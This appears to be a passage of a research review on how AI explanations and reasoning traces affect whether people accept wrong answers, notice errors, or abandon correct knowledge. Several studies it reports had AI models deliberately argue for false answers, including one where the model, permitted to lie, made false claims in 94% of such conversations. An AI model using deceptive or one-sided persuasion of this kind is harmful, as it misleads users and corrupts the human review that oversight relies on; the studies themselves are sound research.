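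Other ratings suggest that participants could barely tell good explanations from bad ones. When asked whether Theta's response offered a good justification, they rated explanations of right answers 5.52 out of 7 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. They rated bare answers below 3. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no links, 65.3% wanted to ask one after a bare answer, but only 27.6% did after an explanation.

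Links to sources, by contrast, increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10 when shown without an explanation. Only about 28% of people clicked on any link, but 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answers when they conflicted with the sources. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers. People were also slightly less likely to click when there was an explanation, perhaps because they felt they had already seen the evidence.

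Kim and colleagues found that participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The one about Brazil, for example, gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two thirds. So a flawed explanation can make readers less likely to accept a wrong answer if the flaw is visible. But the researchers found these contradictions in ChatGPT's text rather than planting them, and with only three questions it is hard to separate the effect of the contradiction from the effect of the question. Testing which errors people overlook requires experiments that plant them deliberately.

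### Reasoning as help with a problem

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested how visible reasoning affects people who use an AI to help them solve problems. The study gave 559 participants ten multiple-choice logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Participants could chat with an AI before answering each problem. One group saw only the AI's answer. A second saw a summary of its reasoning followed by the answer. A third saw a full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers predicted, in a preregistration, that both kinds of reasoning would improve scores.

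| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting the system was (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Summaries of the reasoning had no measurable effect on scores, and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect of more than about 0.4 of a problem in either direction. Full traces lowered scores by about half a standard deviation. Yet both raised trust by roughly the same amount, and people found both much more engaging than bare answers.

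The full-trace group's lower score may reflect two kinds of failure. People lose points when they follow the AI on problems it got wrong, and also when a trace confuses them and they abandon a right answer. Fernandes and colleagues do not break the scores down in a way that would separate the two, but some of their results suggest that full traces led people to accept more wrong answers. The AI was right on five of the ten problems, so anyone who copied all its answers would have scored 5, and the full-trace group's 5.46 is closer to that than 6.18 is. The participants' own descriptions also fit this explanation. In the full-trace group, 35.3% described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. One person wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested".

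Another problem with the comparison is that the groups did not all use the same model. GPT-5 does not reveal its full traces, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for the group that saw them. They controlled for accuracy by choosing problems on which both models gave the same answers, but the models may still differ in how clearly they write and how well they handle follow-up questions. The finding that summaries raise trust without raising scores is more secure, because the answer-only and summary groups both used GPT-5.

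Fernandes and colleagues also report that people who saw full traces overestimated their scores the most, by 2.44 problems compared with 1.74 for people who saw only answers. Estimates were close to 8 in every group, so the larger overestimate came from people with traces doing worse without realising it, rather than from traces raising their estimates.

### Wrong reasoning beside a right answer

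In all of these experiments, the answer was wrong. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the reasoning. Its 68 participants each asked an AI six factual questions and decided whether to accept each answer. Three answers came with correct reasoning and three with reasoning that contained a planted flaw. In the published example, the AI correctly says that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning first places Miami in California, then notes that it lies on the Atlantic, and concludes that it isn't on the West Coast.

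Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The answers were correct even when the reasoning was flawed, so accepting them wasn't overreliance. Anyone who knows where Miami is, for example, should accept a correct answer about its location either way. If anything, some people made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct answer because of its reasoning. No group saw the answers alone, so the study can't show whether either kind of visible reasoning raised acceptance.

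A single sentence expressing confidence or doubt affected participants' acceptance of answers about as much as a factual error did. Participants accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a statement of confidence, 84% when it ended with a statement of doubt, and 91% when it ended with neither. Sun and colleagues added these sentences to correct and flawed reasoning alike, so the stated confidence carried no information about quality.

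### Why the results differ

The origin of the reasoning may matter most. The explanations in the trivia experiment, and the one-sided explanations of exam problems, came from a model told to argue that a particular answer was correct. Acceptance of wrong answers rose in both experiments, although the second rise was well within chance. The traces and summaries of exam problems came from an actual attempt to find the answer, and acceptance of wrong answers stayed flat or fell slightly. A model arguing for a given answer will leave out whatever doesn't help its case, while a failed attempt to find the answer may still contain the point where it failed. This comparison draws on small and rather different studies, but it would be worth testing directly, particularly since readers of a commercial product often can't tell which kind of text they are reading.

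The effect of visible reasoning also depends on how often people accept wrong answers without it. In the trivia experiment, people agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers before reading any explanation, which left little room for reasoning to increase agreement. With exam problems, the starting rate was 54.2%, close to chance. People can partly work through logic problems themselves, and reading the AI's reasoning can replace that effort. About a fifth of the people shown full traces said they formed their own view before comparing it with the AI's, compared with 28.6% of those shown summaries.

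A longer trace probably gives people more chances to spot a mistake, but also makes it easier to lose track. Bhambri and colleagues found that people rated raw traces as the most mentally demanding kind of reasoning. In the LSAT-style experiment, about a tenth of the full-trace group complained that the text was too long or confusing, and one person asked the AI to "dumb it down". Yet the group did not report a higher workload than people who saw only answers, possibly because many of them skimmed the traces.

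The order in which people see the trace and the answer could also matter. Fernandes and colleagues hid the answer behind a button so that people would think for themselves before seeing it. But a trace usually reveals its conclusion well before the end, so many people may have known the AI's answer before they reached the button. Sun and colleagues compared reasoning that appeared at once, after a short delay, or only on request, and found no significant difference. With about 23 people per version, the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

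## Do reviewers still back an explanation after noticing its error?

In Park and colleagues' experiment on moral scenarios, people who noticed an error in an AI's reasoning trusted the AI much less, but their agreement with its conclusion seemed to change only a little. This is the main finding on the third claim, that people back an error they have noticed. It supports that claim less than it appears to, because a reader can reject a bad argument and still have good reasons to accept its conclusion.

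### Planting errors in moral arguments

Each of the 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of the situation, the AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict, such as "morally wrong". The verdict matched a label reflecting most people's view of the scenario in only half of the conditions. Park and colleagues had GPT-4 write sound reasoning for each verdict, checked all of it by hand, and then planted one error in the reasoning for three quarters of the conditions.

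Suppose a picture shows a man pocketing a wallet that a woman has just dropped, and the AI concludes that this is wrong. The researchers used three types of error, which in this case might look like this:

- Omission: the reasoning leaves out a step that the verdict depends on, such as that the man saw her drop the wallet.
- Contradiction: the reasoning first notes that he kept quiet, then states that he called after her.
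- Invention: the reasoning mentions an accomplice who appears in neither the picture nor the description.

Participants rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7. Trust meant being willing to let the system make similar judgements without human review, so a low trust score is a sensible response to any serious mistake.

### Which errors people noticed

Participants reported an error in 39% of the arguments with an omission, 69% of those with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invention and 15.5% of those with no error. Omissions were the hardest to spot, presumably because readers fill the gap themselves. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention, in which case answering "no error" would not mean that participants weren't paying attention.

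The results look quite different depending on whether the verdict matched the label:

| Reasoning | Matching verdict: reported an error | Agreement | Trust | Other verdict: reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |
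| Invention | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 |

(The two rates for inventions average 64.5% rather than 66%, perhaps because the groups weren't exactly equal in size.)

Park and colleagues conclude that people who endorse a verdict scrutinise the reasoning less. Error reports rise when the verdict goes against the label, but so do false alarms, from 4% to 27%. With false alarms subtracted for a fairer comparison, a planted omission raises error reports by 27 percentage points when the verdict matches the label and 21 points when it doesn't. The increases are 51 and 55 points for contradictions, and 47 and 51 points for inventions.

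By this measure, people were about equally good at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning whichever verdict they saw. Those who saw an unpopular verdict were mainly more willing to report an error. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants took their disagreement with the verdict as evidence that the reasoning contained an error. So participants who reported an error hadn't necessarily noticed the actual one, which matters for the results that follow.

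### What people did after reporting an error

The most important numbers for the third claim compare people who reported an error in flawed reasoning with people who didn't:

| | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reasoning, reported an error | 3.30 | 1.99 |
| Flawed reasoning, reported none | 4.08 | 3.12 |
| Clean reasoning | 4.21 | 3.23 |

People who missed the error rated the AI almost as highly as people who read error-free reasoning. Those who reported an error gave much lower trust ratings and somewhat lower agreement ratings.

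But even the difference in agreement may have little to do with noticing. Participants reported more errors when the verdict went against the label, and they also agreed less with those verdicts. If each condition had 100 participants, as Park and colleagues planned, we can estimate how much of the difference this accounts for:

1. With flawed reasoning, average agreement was 4.82 for matching verdicts and 2.44 for the others.
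2. About 40% of the people who reported an error had seen a matching verdict, so even if noticing had no effect, we would expect them to average about 3.39.
3. About 64% of the people who missed the error had seen a matching verdict, so we would expect them to average about 3.96.

The verdicts alone would therefore produce about 0.6 of the 0.8-point difference that the researchers found. The same calculation for trust gives 0.4 of 1.1 points, so most of the fall in trust remains after allowing for the verdict.

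The published correlations fit this. Reporting an error correlated only weakly with agreement, at −0.15 among participants who saw matching verdicts and −0.20 among those who saw the other verdicts. Its correlations with trust were stronger, at −0.41 and −0.42 respectively. People who noticed an error seem mostly to have kept their view of the verdict but lost confidence in the system that argued for it.

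For matching verdicts, agreement fell from 5.86 with clean reasoning to between 4.62 and 5.15 with flawed reasoning. Participants were randomly assigned to clean or flawed reasoning, so the drop is good evidence that the planted errors made people less willing to agree. Still, average agreement stayed above the midpoint of the scale even when the reasoning contained contradictions, which more than half of the participants reported.

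Park and colleagues do not publish the share of people who reported an error and still gave a rating of 5 or more, so we can't tell how many backed an error after noticing it. The averages only set an upper limit on that share. An average agreement of 3.30 could mean that 57.5% of people answered 5 and everyone else answered 1, or that nobody answered above 4. For trust, the upper limit is about 25%. The researchers could calculate the share for single answers from the responses they already have.

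An appendix reports how many people *missed* an error and gave a rating of 5 or more for either agreement or trust. With matching verdicts, they made up 42% of participants who read an argument with an omission, 11% of those who read one with a contradiction, and 9% of those who read one with an invention. These figures differ from the corresponding ones in the main results, and they concern the second claim, that people miss errors. Many of these people may also have been right about the verdict.

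### Agreeing with the conclusion of a bad argument

A bad argument for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false. Suppose you already think it wrong to pocket the wallet, and an AI agrees but invents an accomplice in its explanation. That error is no reason to change your mind about the wallet, though it is a good reason not to let the AI judge the next case alone.

An error should still count as some evidence against the verdict if AI systems make more errors when they argue for wrong verdicts. How much it should count depends on what else the reader knows. Suppose that flawed reasoning accompanies 60% of wrong verdicts and 30% of right ones. Finding a flaw then halves the odds that the verdict is right:

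- A reader who was 90% sure of the verdict from the picture alone starts with odds of 9 to 1. These fall to 4.5 to 1, so the reader should still be 82% sure.
- A reader who had no idea starts with even odds. These fall to 1 to 2, so the reader should now think the verdict is probably wrong.

Both readers noticed the same error and reacted correctly, but only the first still agrees with the verdict. To decide whether people agree too much after noticing an error, researchers would need to know what those people thought before they saw the AI's reasoning, and Park and colleagues did not ask about this.

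The triangle question is different because the answer "32 cm" rests only on the sum 5 + 12 + 13, and anyone who notices that the sum is wrong also learns that the perimeter is 30 cm. A reader who still judged 32 cm to be correct would clearly be backing the error, not just giving the answer some credit for its method. These two reactions are harder to tell apart in moral scenarios and in most of the open-ended questions on which developers collect preference comparisons.

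### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. Without changing the content, they had GPT-4 insert hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", moderate terms such as "likely" and "suggests", or boosters such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". The versions differed in length by only 1.5 tokens (word fragments) on average, so length can't explain the results.

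People reported fewer errors when the AI's wording was confident, but their trust did not change. They seem to have examined the reasoning less closely or been less willing to call something an error. If they had simply liked the AI more, we would expect their trust to have risen too.

The results don't clearly separate these two explanations. Participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed arguments overall, so the rates of 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording almost certainly include the clean arguments. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. Park and colleagues found that confident wording lowered detection of all three types of planted error, by up to 10 points for omissions. But to show that people became worse at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning, they would also need to report how the false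 alarm rate changed.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. If about a third of the participants saw each tone, a difference of 6.5 points would arise by chance about one time in eight on a simple test. The researchers used a model that also accounts for some scenarios being harder than others, and they treat the effects they report as significant.

Confident wording is more relevant to the second claim than the third, because it makes people less likely to report an error at all. It could still distort preference data, particularly if annotators also favour assertiveness for its own sake.

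### Models asked to find the same errors

Developers might hope that a language model could detect the errors instead. Park and colleagues gave a model the same arguments with three different instructions. The first was the question the human participants had answered, the second also defined the three types of error, and the third told the model to check for a missing premise.

| Who looked for errors | Clean reasoning wrongly flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Inventions found |
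|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5% | 39% | 69% | 66% |
| Model, same question | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Model, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Model, told to check for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

With the plain question, the model did better than people on inventions and slightly better on contradictions, but worse on omissions. It flagged 31% of the arguments with an omission and 20% of the clean ones, so it could barely tell them apart. With definitions, it flagged 79% of the arguments with an omission and no more of the clean ones. When the researchers pushed the model further to look for omissions, it found a few more but also flagged half of the clean arguments and missed more of the other errors.

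This suggests that what a model finds depends heavily on what someone tells it to look for. Park and colleagues point out that the errors most in need of detection are the ones nobody has anticipated, so nobody can write the helpful instruction for them. People might also find more omissions if they had the definitions, but the experiment didn't test that.

The false alarms also limit how well the model can measure errors in everyday reasoning. When given the definitions, it flagged at least one error in 23% of the explanations that GPT-5.2 wrote for 50 scenarios under ordinary instructions. But it also flagged 20% of the explanations that the researchers had checked and found error-free. Most of the errors it flagged in GPT-5.2's reasoning could therefore be false alarms.

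Evidence that a person or model detected a flaw wouldn't be enough to settle the third claim, because either could still excuse the flaw.

### Arguments that don't support their conclusion

If people stop supporting an argument once they notice its flaw, arguments with obvious logical gaps should persuade less. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found some evidence for this. They had 589 people rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's opinion and could revise their rating. One group saw only a label, such as "This is false". Another saw the label followed by "because" and an explanation that GPT-3 had written.

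Some of the labels and explanations were deceptive, presenting a false headline as true or a true one as false. Deceptive labels misled people even without an explanation. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. This is more evidence that people accept wrong answers when a model gives reasons for them, as in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues.

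The researchers also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. In a valid explanation, the premises would guarantee the conclusion if they were true. For example, a false headline might claim that a new tax will double the price of petrol. The explanation "True, because the tax on each litre equals the current price" is valid, though its premise is false. "True, because many drivers are worried about petrol prices" is invalid, since drivers can worry about a rise that never happens.

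People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the missing connection. If they did, this counts against the third claim, because noticing the flaw made them less likely to accept the argument. But the researchers didn't ask participants whether they had noticed the flaw. An invalid explanation might also be less persuasive because it is vague or off the point, even to a reader who couldn't identify the flaw.

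For true headlines, a deceptive explanation is an argument that the headline is false. If invalid arguments persuade less, people should have kept more of their belief in the headline when the argument was invalid. The estimate was in the opposite direction (−0.31), though it wasn't statistically significant. A weak argument may make people more sceptical of everything on the screen, including the headline, whichever side the AI has taken.

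The experiment also used only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation. If about half the headlines were true and about half the explanations for each kind were valid, the main result rests on about seven invalid explanations for false headlines, and a few unusually weak ones could have produced it.

Participants who rated their knowledge of a topic higher were *more* likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive AI explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence was the cause. However, participants rated their knowledge after seeing the explanation, which may have made them feel better informed, so the ratings don't measure whether they knew the answer beforehand.

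### Correct advice with a wrong explanation

Accepting a right answer despite its bad reasoning can be sensible, but it can also do harm. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, had 160 people identify the architectural styles of buildings. Some had no help, while others had an AI's advice, either alone, with a correct explanation or with an incorrect one. The researchers focused on cases where the advice was right but the explanation was wrong. For example, an AI might correctly call a cathedral Gothic but cite its round arches, when Gothic arches are typically pointed.

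People who had seen incorrect explanations were later worse at classifying buildings on their own and at explaining how to tell the styles apart. They had apparently learned the wrong rule even though the answer they were given was right. Someone who only needs the name of the style can ignore the explanation without losing anything, but someone who wants to learn how to recognise the style cannot.

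Spitzer and colleagues also found that, while people still had the AI's help, they performed worse if its explanations were incorrect. People given correct advice can do worse only by departing from it, so some participants may have rejected correct advice because the explanation seemed wrong to them. This is the opposite of the third claim and resembles Sun and colleagues' finding that people accepted fewer correct answers when the reasoning contained a flaw.

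These two results probably involve different people. A reader who knows something about architecture may spot the wrong explanation and distrust the advice, while a beginner may accept the explanation. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier work by Morrison and others on identifying birds, in which incorrect explanations misled people with no prior knowledge of birds.

### When the correction is on the page

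An experiment with teachers made an error easy to notice. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had 1,339 teachers in Greece review one student exercise each. Each teacher saw a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, next to a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed the mark to either a colleague or an algorithm. The mark was always wrong, because each exercise had either four correct answers, which deserve 8 out of 10, or one, which deserves 2.

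The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points.

| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Even with the list in front of them, teachers gave marks that were, on average, at least about half as far from the fair mark as the suggested mark was. This could be because people back errors they can see, but there are other possible explanations. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of the distance may reflect how teachers would have marked anyway. A teacher might give a struggling student more than 2 out of 10 for effort, or might not weight all five answers equally. Goulas and colleagues also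 didn't ask whether teachers had noticed that the suggested mark was wrong.

The researchers assigned the label at random, so the experiment can show its effect. When teachers thought an algorithm had suggested a harsh mark, they left it further from the fair one. Goulas and colleagues put the increase in distance at 22%, or 0.3 of a mark, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. Without the adjustment, it is about 14%, or 0.2 of a mark. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference.

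Their explanation is that teachers hesitate to overrule a harsh algorithm because they see it as competent. Teachers who rated the grader's ability higher did leave larger errors in harsh marks. But they gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so they may have been justifying that choice. The explanation also fits poorly with the finding that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks.

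The algorithm gave no reasons for its mark, so the experiment isn't about visible reasoning. It is relevant to the third claim because it suggests that people may not fully correct an error even when it is easy to see. An explanation for the suggested mark might have made teachers more deferential or given them something to object to. Goulas and colleagues propose testing this.

### Choosing between two answers

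None of these experiments had reviewers both choose between two answers and mark the errors in them, so the third claim still hasn't been tested directly in that form. Asking people afterwards whether they noticed any errors wouldn't be enough. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that at least 81.6% of participants in each group said at the end that they had detected errors in the AI's results, but they may not have noticed the particular errors they accepted.

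The results from moral scenarios suggest what such a test might find. If two answers reach the same verdict, a reviewer who notices an error in one will probably choose the other, since noticing an error is associated with a large fall in trust and the shared verdict gives no reason to prefer either answer. If the answers reach different verdicts, the reviewer may choose the flawed one because they already agree with its verdict, and treat the error as minor. The preference data would then rank a flawed argument above a sound one, even though the reviewer noticed the flaw and was never persuaded by the argument.

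## Does knowing the right answer protect a reviewer?

Knowing the right answer only partly protects people from a wrong AI answer. Jones and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question. Students who had answered a question correctly and were almost certain of their answer still switched to the wrong one 42% of the time after a short conversation with an AI. This is the most direct evidence for the fourth claim, that visible reasoning leads people to give up their own correct knowledge. It is less clear how much of the effect came from the reasoning, or how often it was unreasonable to switch.

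A study of this claim should count how often people keep their own correct answer when the AI's answer is wrong. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) defines this measure and another for how often people switch to the AI's answer when the AI is right. A study needs both measures to tell good judgement from stubbornness, because someone who never changes their mind keeps every correct answer but never corrects a wrong one.

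### Arguing people out of a correct answer

Jones and colleagues tested 420 psychology students in the third of their four experiments. For each student, they picked the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, out of 30 on science, probability, logic and general knowledge. Confidence in these answers averaged 95%. An AI (GPT-4.5) then argued for the wrong option. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, but the AI had to argue for day 5.

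About half of the students messaged the AI. The others saw only a one-line hint that named the wrong option as correct and gave no reasons. Of the students who messaged the AI, 42% switched to the wrong option, compared with 17% of those who saw the hint. The researchers estimated from the students' stated confidence that about 3% would have switched by chance.

Before this question, each student had discussed four others with the same AI or received hints about them. The AI had supported the right answer either every time or never. Some students also received ground-truth feedback, meaning that they learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many then gave up their correct answer on the last question:

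| | AI right on all four earlier questions | AI wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who got feedback relied much less on an AI that had always been wrong. The share who still switched, 21%, was not significantly above chance. Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. Each group had 39 to 61 students, so each percentage could be off by about 14 points.

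Students without feedback had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. When the AI disagreed with them on the earlier questions, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But resisting some of its false claims did not make them warier of the AI itself. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

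### How much confidence helps

People who are unsure of their answer are much easier to persuade. In the first two experiments, students had little confidence in their answer to the last question (21% and 23% on average), and the AI argued for the option they had rejected. With feedback, the AI persuaded 95% of students if it had been right on all the earlier questions, 80% if it had been right on half, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, it persuaded about 90% regardless of its record.

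The fourth experiment used adults recruited online, who were about 90% confident and always received feedback. Their adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. On the last question, when the person being advised started with the right answer and the adviser argued for a false one, GPT-5 persuaded them 63% of the time and human advisers 33%.

Jones and colleagues also combined the first and last questions from all four experiments, where possible, to see how people's confidence affected whether an AI persuaded them. Among people who were initially right, their model predicts that the AI would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people who were initially wrong, the predictions for the same confidence levels are 83% and 77%. Confidence therefore protected people better when their answer was correct, which suggests that people who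 were right had some real understanding to draw on.

In the third experiment, this advantage for the truth appeared in conversations but not with hints. A student who understands why the jar is half full on day 9 can find the flaw in an argument for day 5, but a hint contains no argument to examine. The AI also conceded in 54% of conversations when Jones and colleagues told it to argue for day 5.

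General expertise was less useful. People who rated their knowledge of physics, logic or probability higher gave more correct answers at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. Self-reported knowledge of the subject also gave no consistent protection in the experiments with exam problems and news headlines. However, Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

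It's also debatable whether the students in the third experiment *knew* the answers they gave up. Jones and colleagues chose questions that many people get wrong, and 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. Some students who were confident and right must have understood the problem, but others probably had a strong hunch that happened to be correct. The last question was most often whether there are more possible chess positions or more atoms in the universe, which few people can work out. So the experiment shows that people give up correct answers they feel sure of, and the students did know some of those answers.

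### What a conversation adds to a hint

The 25-point gap between conversations and hints reflects flattery and other tactics as well as reasoning. Jones and colleagues told the AI that it could lie, and it made false claims in 94% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer. It used calculations or mathematical steps in 45% of all conversations, but the researchers did not find a link between these and success. That analysis is correlational, so it doesn't show that the calculations were useless. A third group that read one written argument and could not reply would have helped isolate the effect of the reasoning.

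The students also earned nothing for being right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests this may matter. In its five experiments, people could decline to answer, and some could consult an AI whose advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, those with access to the AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so the AI must have led some people to miss questions they would otherwise have got right. When accuracy earned money, people consulted the AI less and answered more accurately.

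But this comparison between groups can't show that anyone gave up an answer they already had. Some people may never have worked out the answer because the AI had supplied one. That also makes the final result worse, but it's different from abandoning an answer you know after reading an argument.

### Knowing something that the AI does not

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, come closer to isolating visible reasoning. They had 752 people act as hiring managers, who studied ten past hiring decisions and then assessed new candidates. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw ratings for education and experience, the same ratings the AI had. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for "personality fit", as if they had met the candidate in person. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told participants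 so. Of the three ratings, it carried the most weight in the formula that determined the correct decisions.

Participants first made their own decision about each candidate, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned money for each correct decision but received no feedback. One group saw only the recommendation, while the others also saw one or three paragraphs of reasoning.

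| | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy with the extra rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

In every group, people used the extra rating to overrule the AI more often and became more accurate. But over 20 candidates, those who saw reasoning overruled it about 3.7 times, compared with 4.5 times for those who saw none. That is perhaps a fifth fewer overrides, so "crowds out" in the title is strong wording. Three paragraphs of reasoning had about the same effect as one.

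The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret. The last row compares each group's accuracy before and after it received the extra rating. Chen and colleagues note that reasoning made people slightly more accurate while they had the same information as the AI, so their accuracy rose less partly because it started higher. The smaller rise alone doesn't show that people who saw reasoning finished with worse decisions. The difference in agreement is better evidence that they made less use of what they knew.

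The most relevant measure for the fourth claim would be how often people abandoned a correct first decision. The researchers recorded first decisions but mainly analyzed final agreement and accuracy. Also, participants who knew a candidate's personality rating didn't necessarily know whether to hire that person. The experiment supports the milder claim that people give less weight to a relevant fact when only they have it.

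A model had also rewritten the reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw trace. For the longer version, the model was instructed to give three reasons that supported the final decision. For the shorter version, it was instructed to state a clear decision and avoid conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Both versions were supposed to read as though the AI was still making up its mind. Any doubts in the original trace were unlikely to survive the rewrite. The text therefore resembles the one-sided explanations that raised acceptance of wrong answers in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, and a trace with its doubts intact might have had a different effect.

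### Do trained tutors resist better?

Professional training might protect reviewers even though self-rated expertise doesn't. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Knows Best?* with 47 trained tutors and 48 people without that training. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise mentions something specific the student did, preferably the effort involved, so "good job" alone would not count.

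Everyone judged 20 examples under each of five conditions: no AI, a label from GPT-4, the label with written reasoning, the label with key phrases highlighted, and the label with both. The AI was right on 16 of every 20 examples. The researchers made sure it was right on the first five so that people wouldn't lose confidence in it early.

| | Tutors wrong when the AI was wrong | Others wrong when the AI was wrong | Tutors wrong when the AI was right | Others wrong when the AI was right |
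|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Label | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Label and reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Label and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Label and both | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

(Participants in the "No AI" condition saw no labels, so that row shows how often they made the same mistakes unaided.)

When the AI gave only a label, tutors followed its mistakes 9.5 percentage points less often than other participants did. When it also gave written reasoning, the gap shrank to 4.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The gap may have narrowed by chance, so this doesn't show that reasoning erased the tutors' advantage. When participants saw highlighting as well as reasoning, the gap was 12 points.

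There is better evidence that seeing the AI's reasoning made people in general more willing to follow it. Across both groups, the reasoning significantly increased errors when the AI was wrong and reduced them when it was right, without significantly improving overall accuracy. This is evidence that visible reasoning leads people to accept wrong answers, but it doesn't show that they gave up correct answers they already had, because participants saw the AI's label before giving their own answer.

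The tutors' training may not have given them much of an advantage to begin with. Without AI, they judged 69.6% of the examples correctly, compared with 71.4% for the others. They were also more likely to reject the AI's correct labels, which suggests that they trusted the AI less in general and were not especially good at spotting its errors. Copying every AI label would have scored 80%, higher than either group's average in any condition, so these tutors would have done better by deferring to the AI more often.

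### When is it reasonable to defer?

It can be reasonable to give up a correct answer, because you don't know at the time that it is correct. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that the answer to a two-option question is A, and an adviser who is right 90% of the time says B. We can work out what the reviewer should think by imagining 1,000 questions like this:

1. The reviewer is right on 800 questions and wrong on 200.
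2. Where the reviewer is right, the adviser is wrong 10% of the time, so they disagree on 80 questions.
3. Where the reviewer is wrong, the adviser is right 90% of the time, so they disagree on 180 questions.
4. They disagree on 260 questions in total, and the adviser is right on 180 of them, or 69%.

The reviewer should therefore think that B is probably right. In general, if the reviewer's confidence is p and the adviser's accuracy is a:

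P(adviser is right, given that they disagree) = a(1 − p) / (a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p)

When a reviewer and an adviser disagree on a two-option question and their errors are independent, the reviewer should favor the adviser's answer if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the reviewer's confidence. If the adviser is 90% accurate, a reviewer who is 95% sure should give the adviser's answer a 32% chance of being right and keep their own.

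Suppose the reviewer who was 80% sure finds an error in the adviser's reasoning. Before this, the odds were 180 to 80, or 2.25 to 1, in the adviser's favour. If such errors are twice as common in arguments for wrong answers as in arguments for right ones, the odds fall to 1.125 to 1, so the adviser is still slightly more likely to be right. The reviewer should return to A only if these errors are more than 2.25 times as common in arguments for wrong answers. A reviewer can therefore notice an error, still side with the adviser and be reasoning correctly. Errors like the false sum in the triangle example, however, would be well over 2.25 times as common in arguments for wrong answers.

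### What the example assumes

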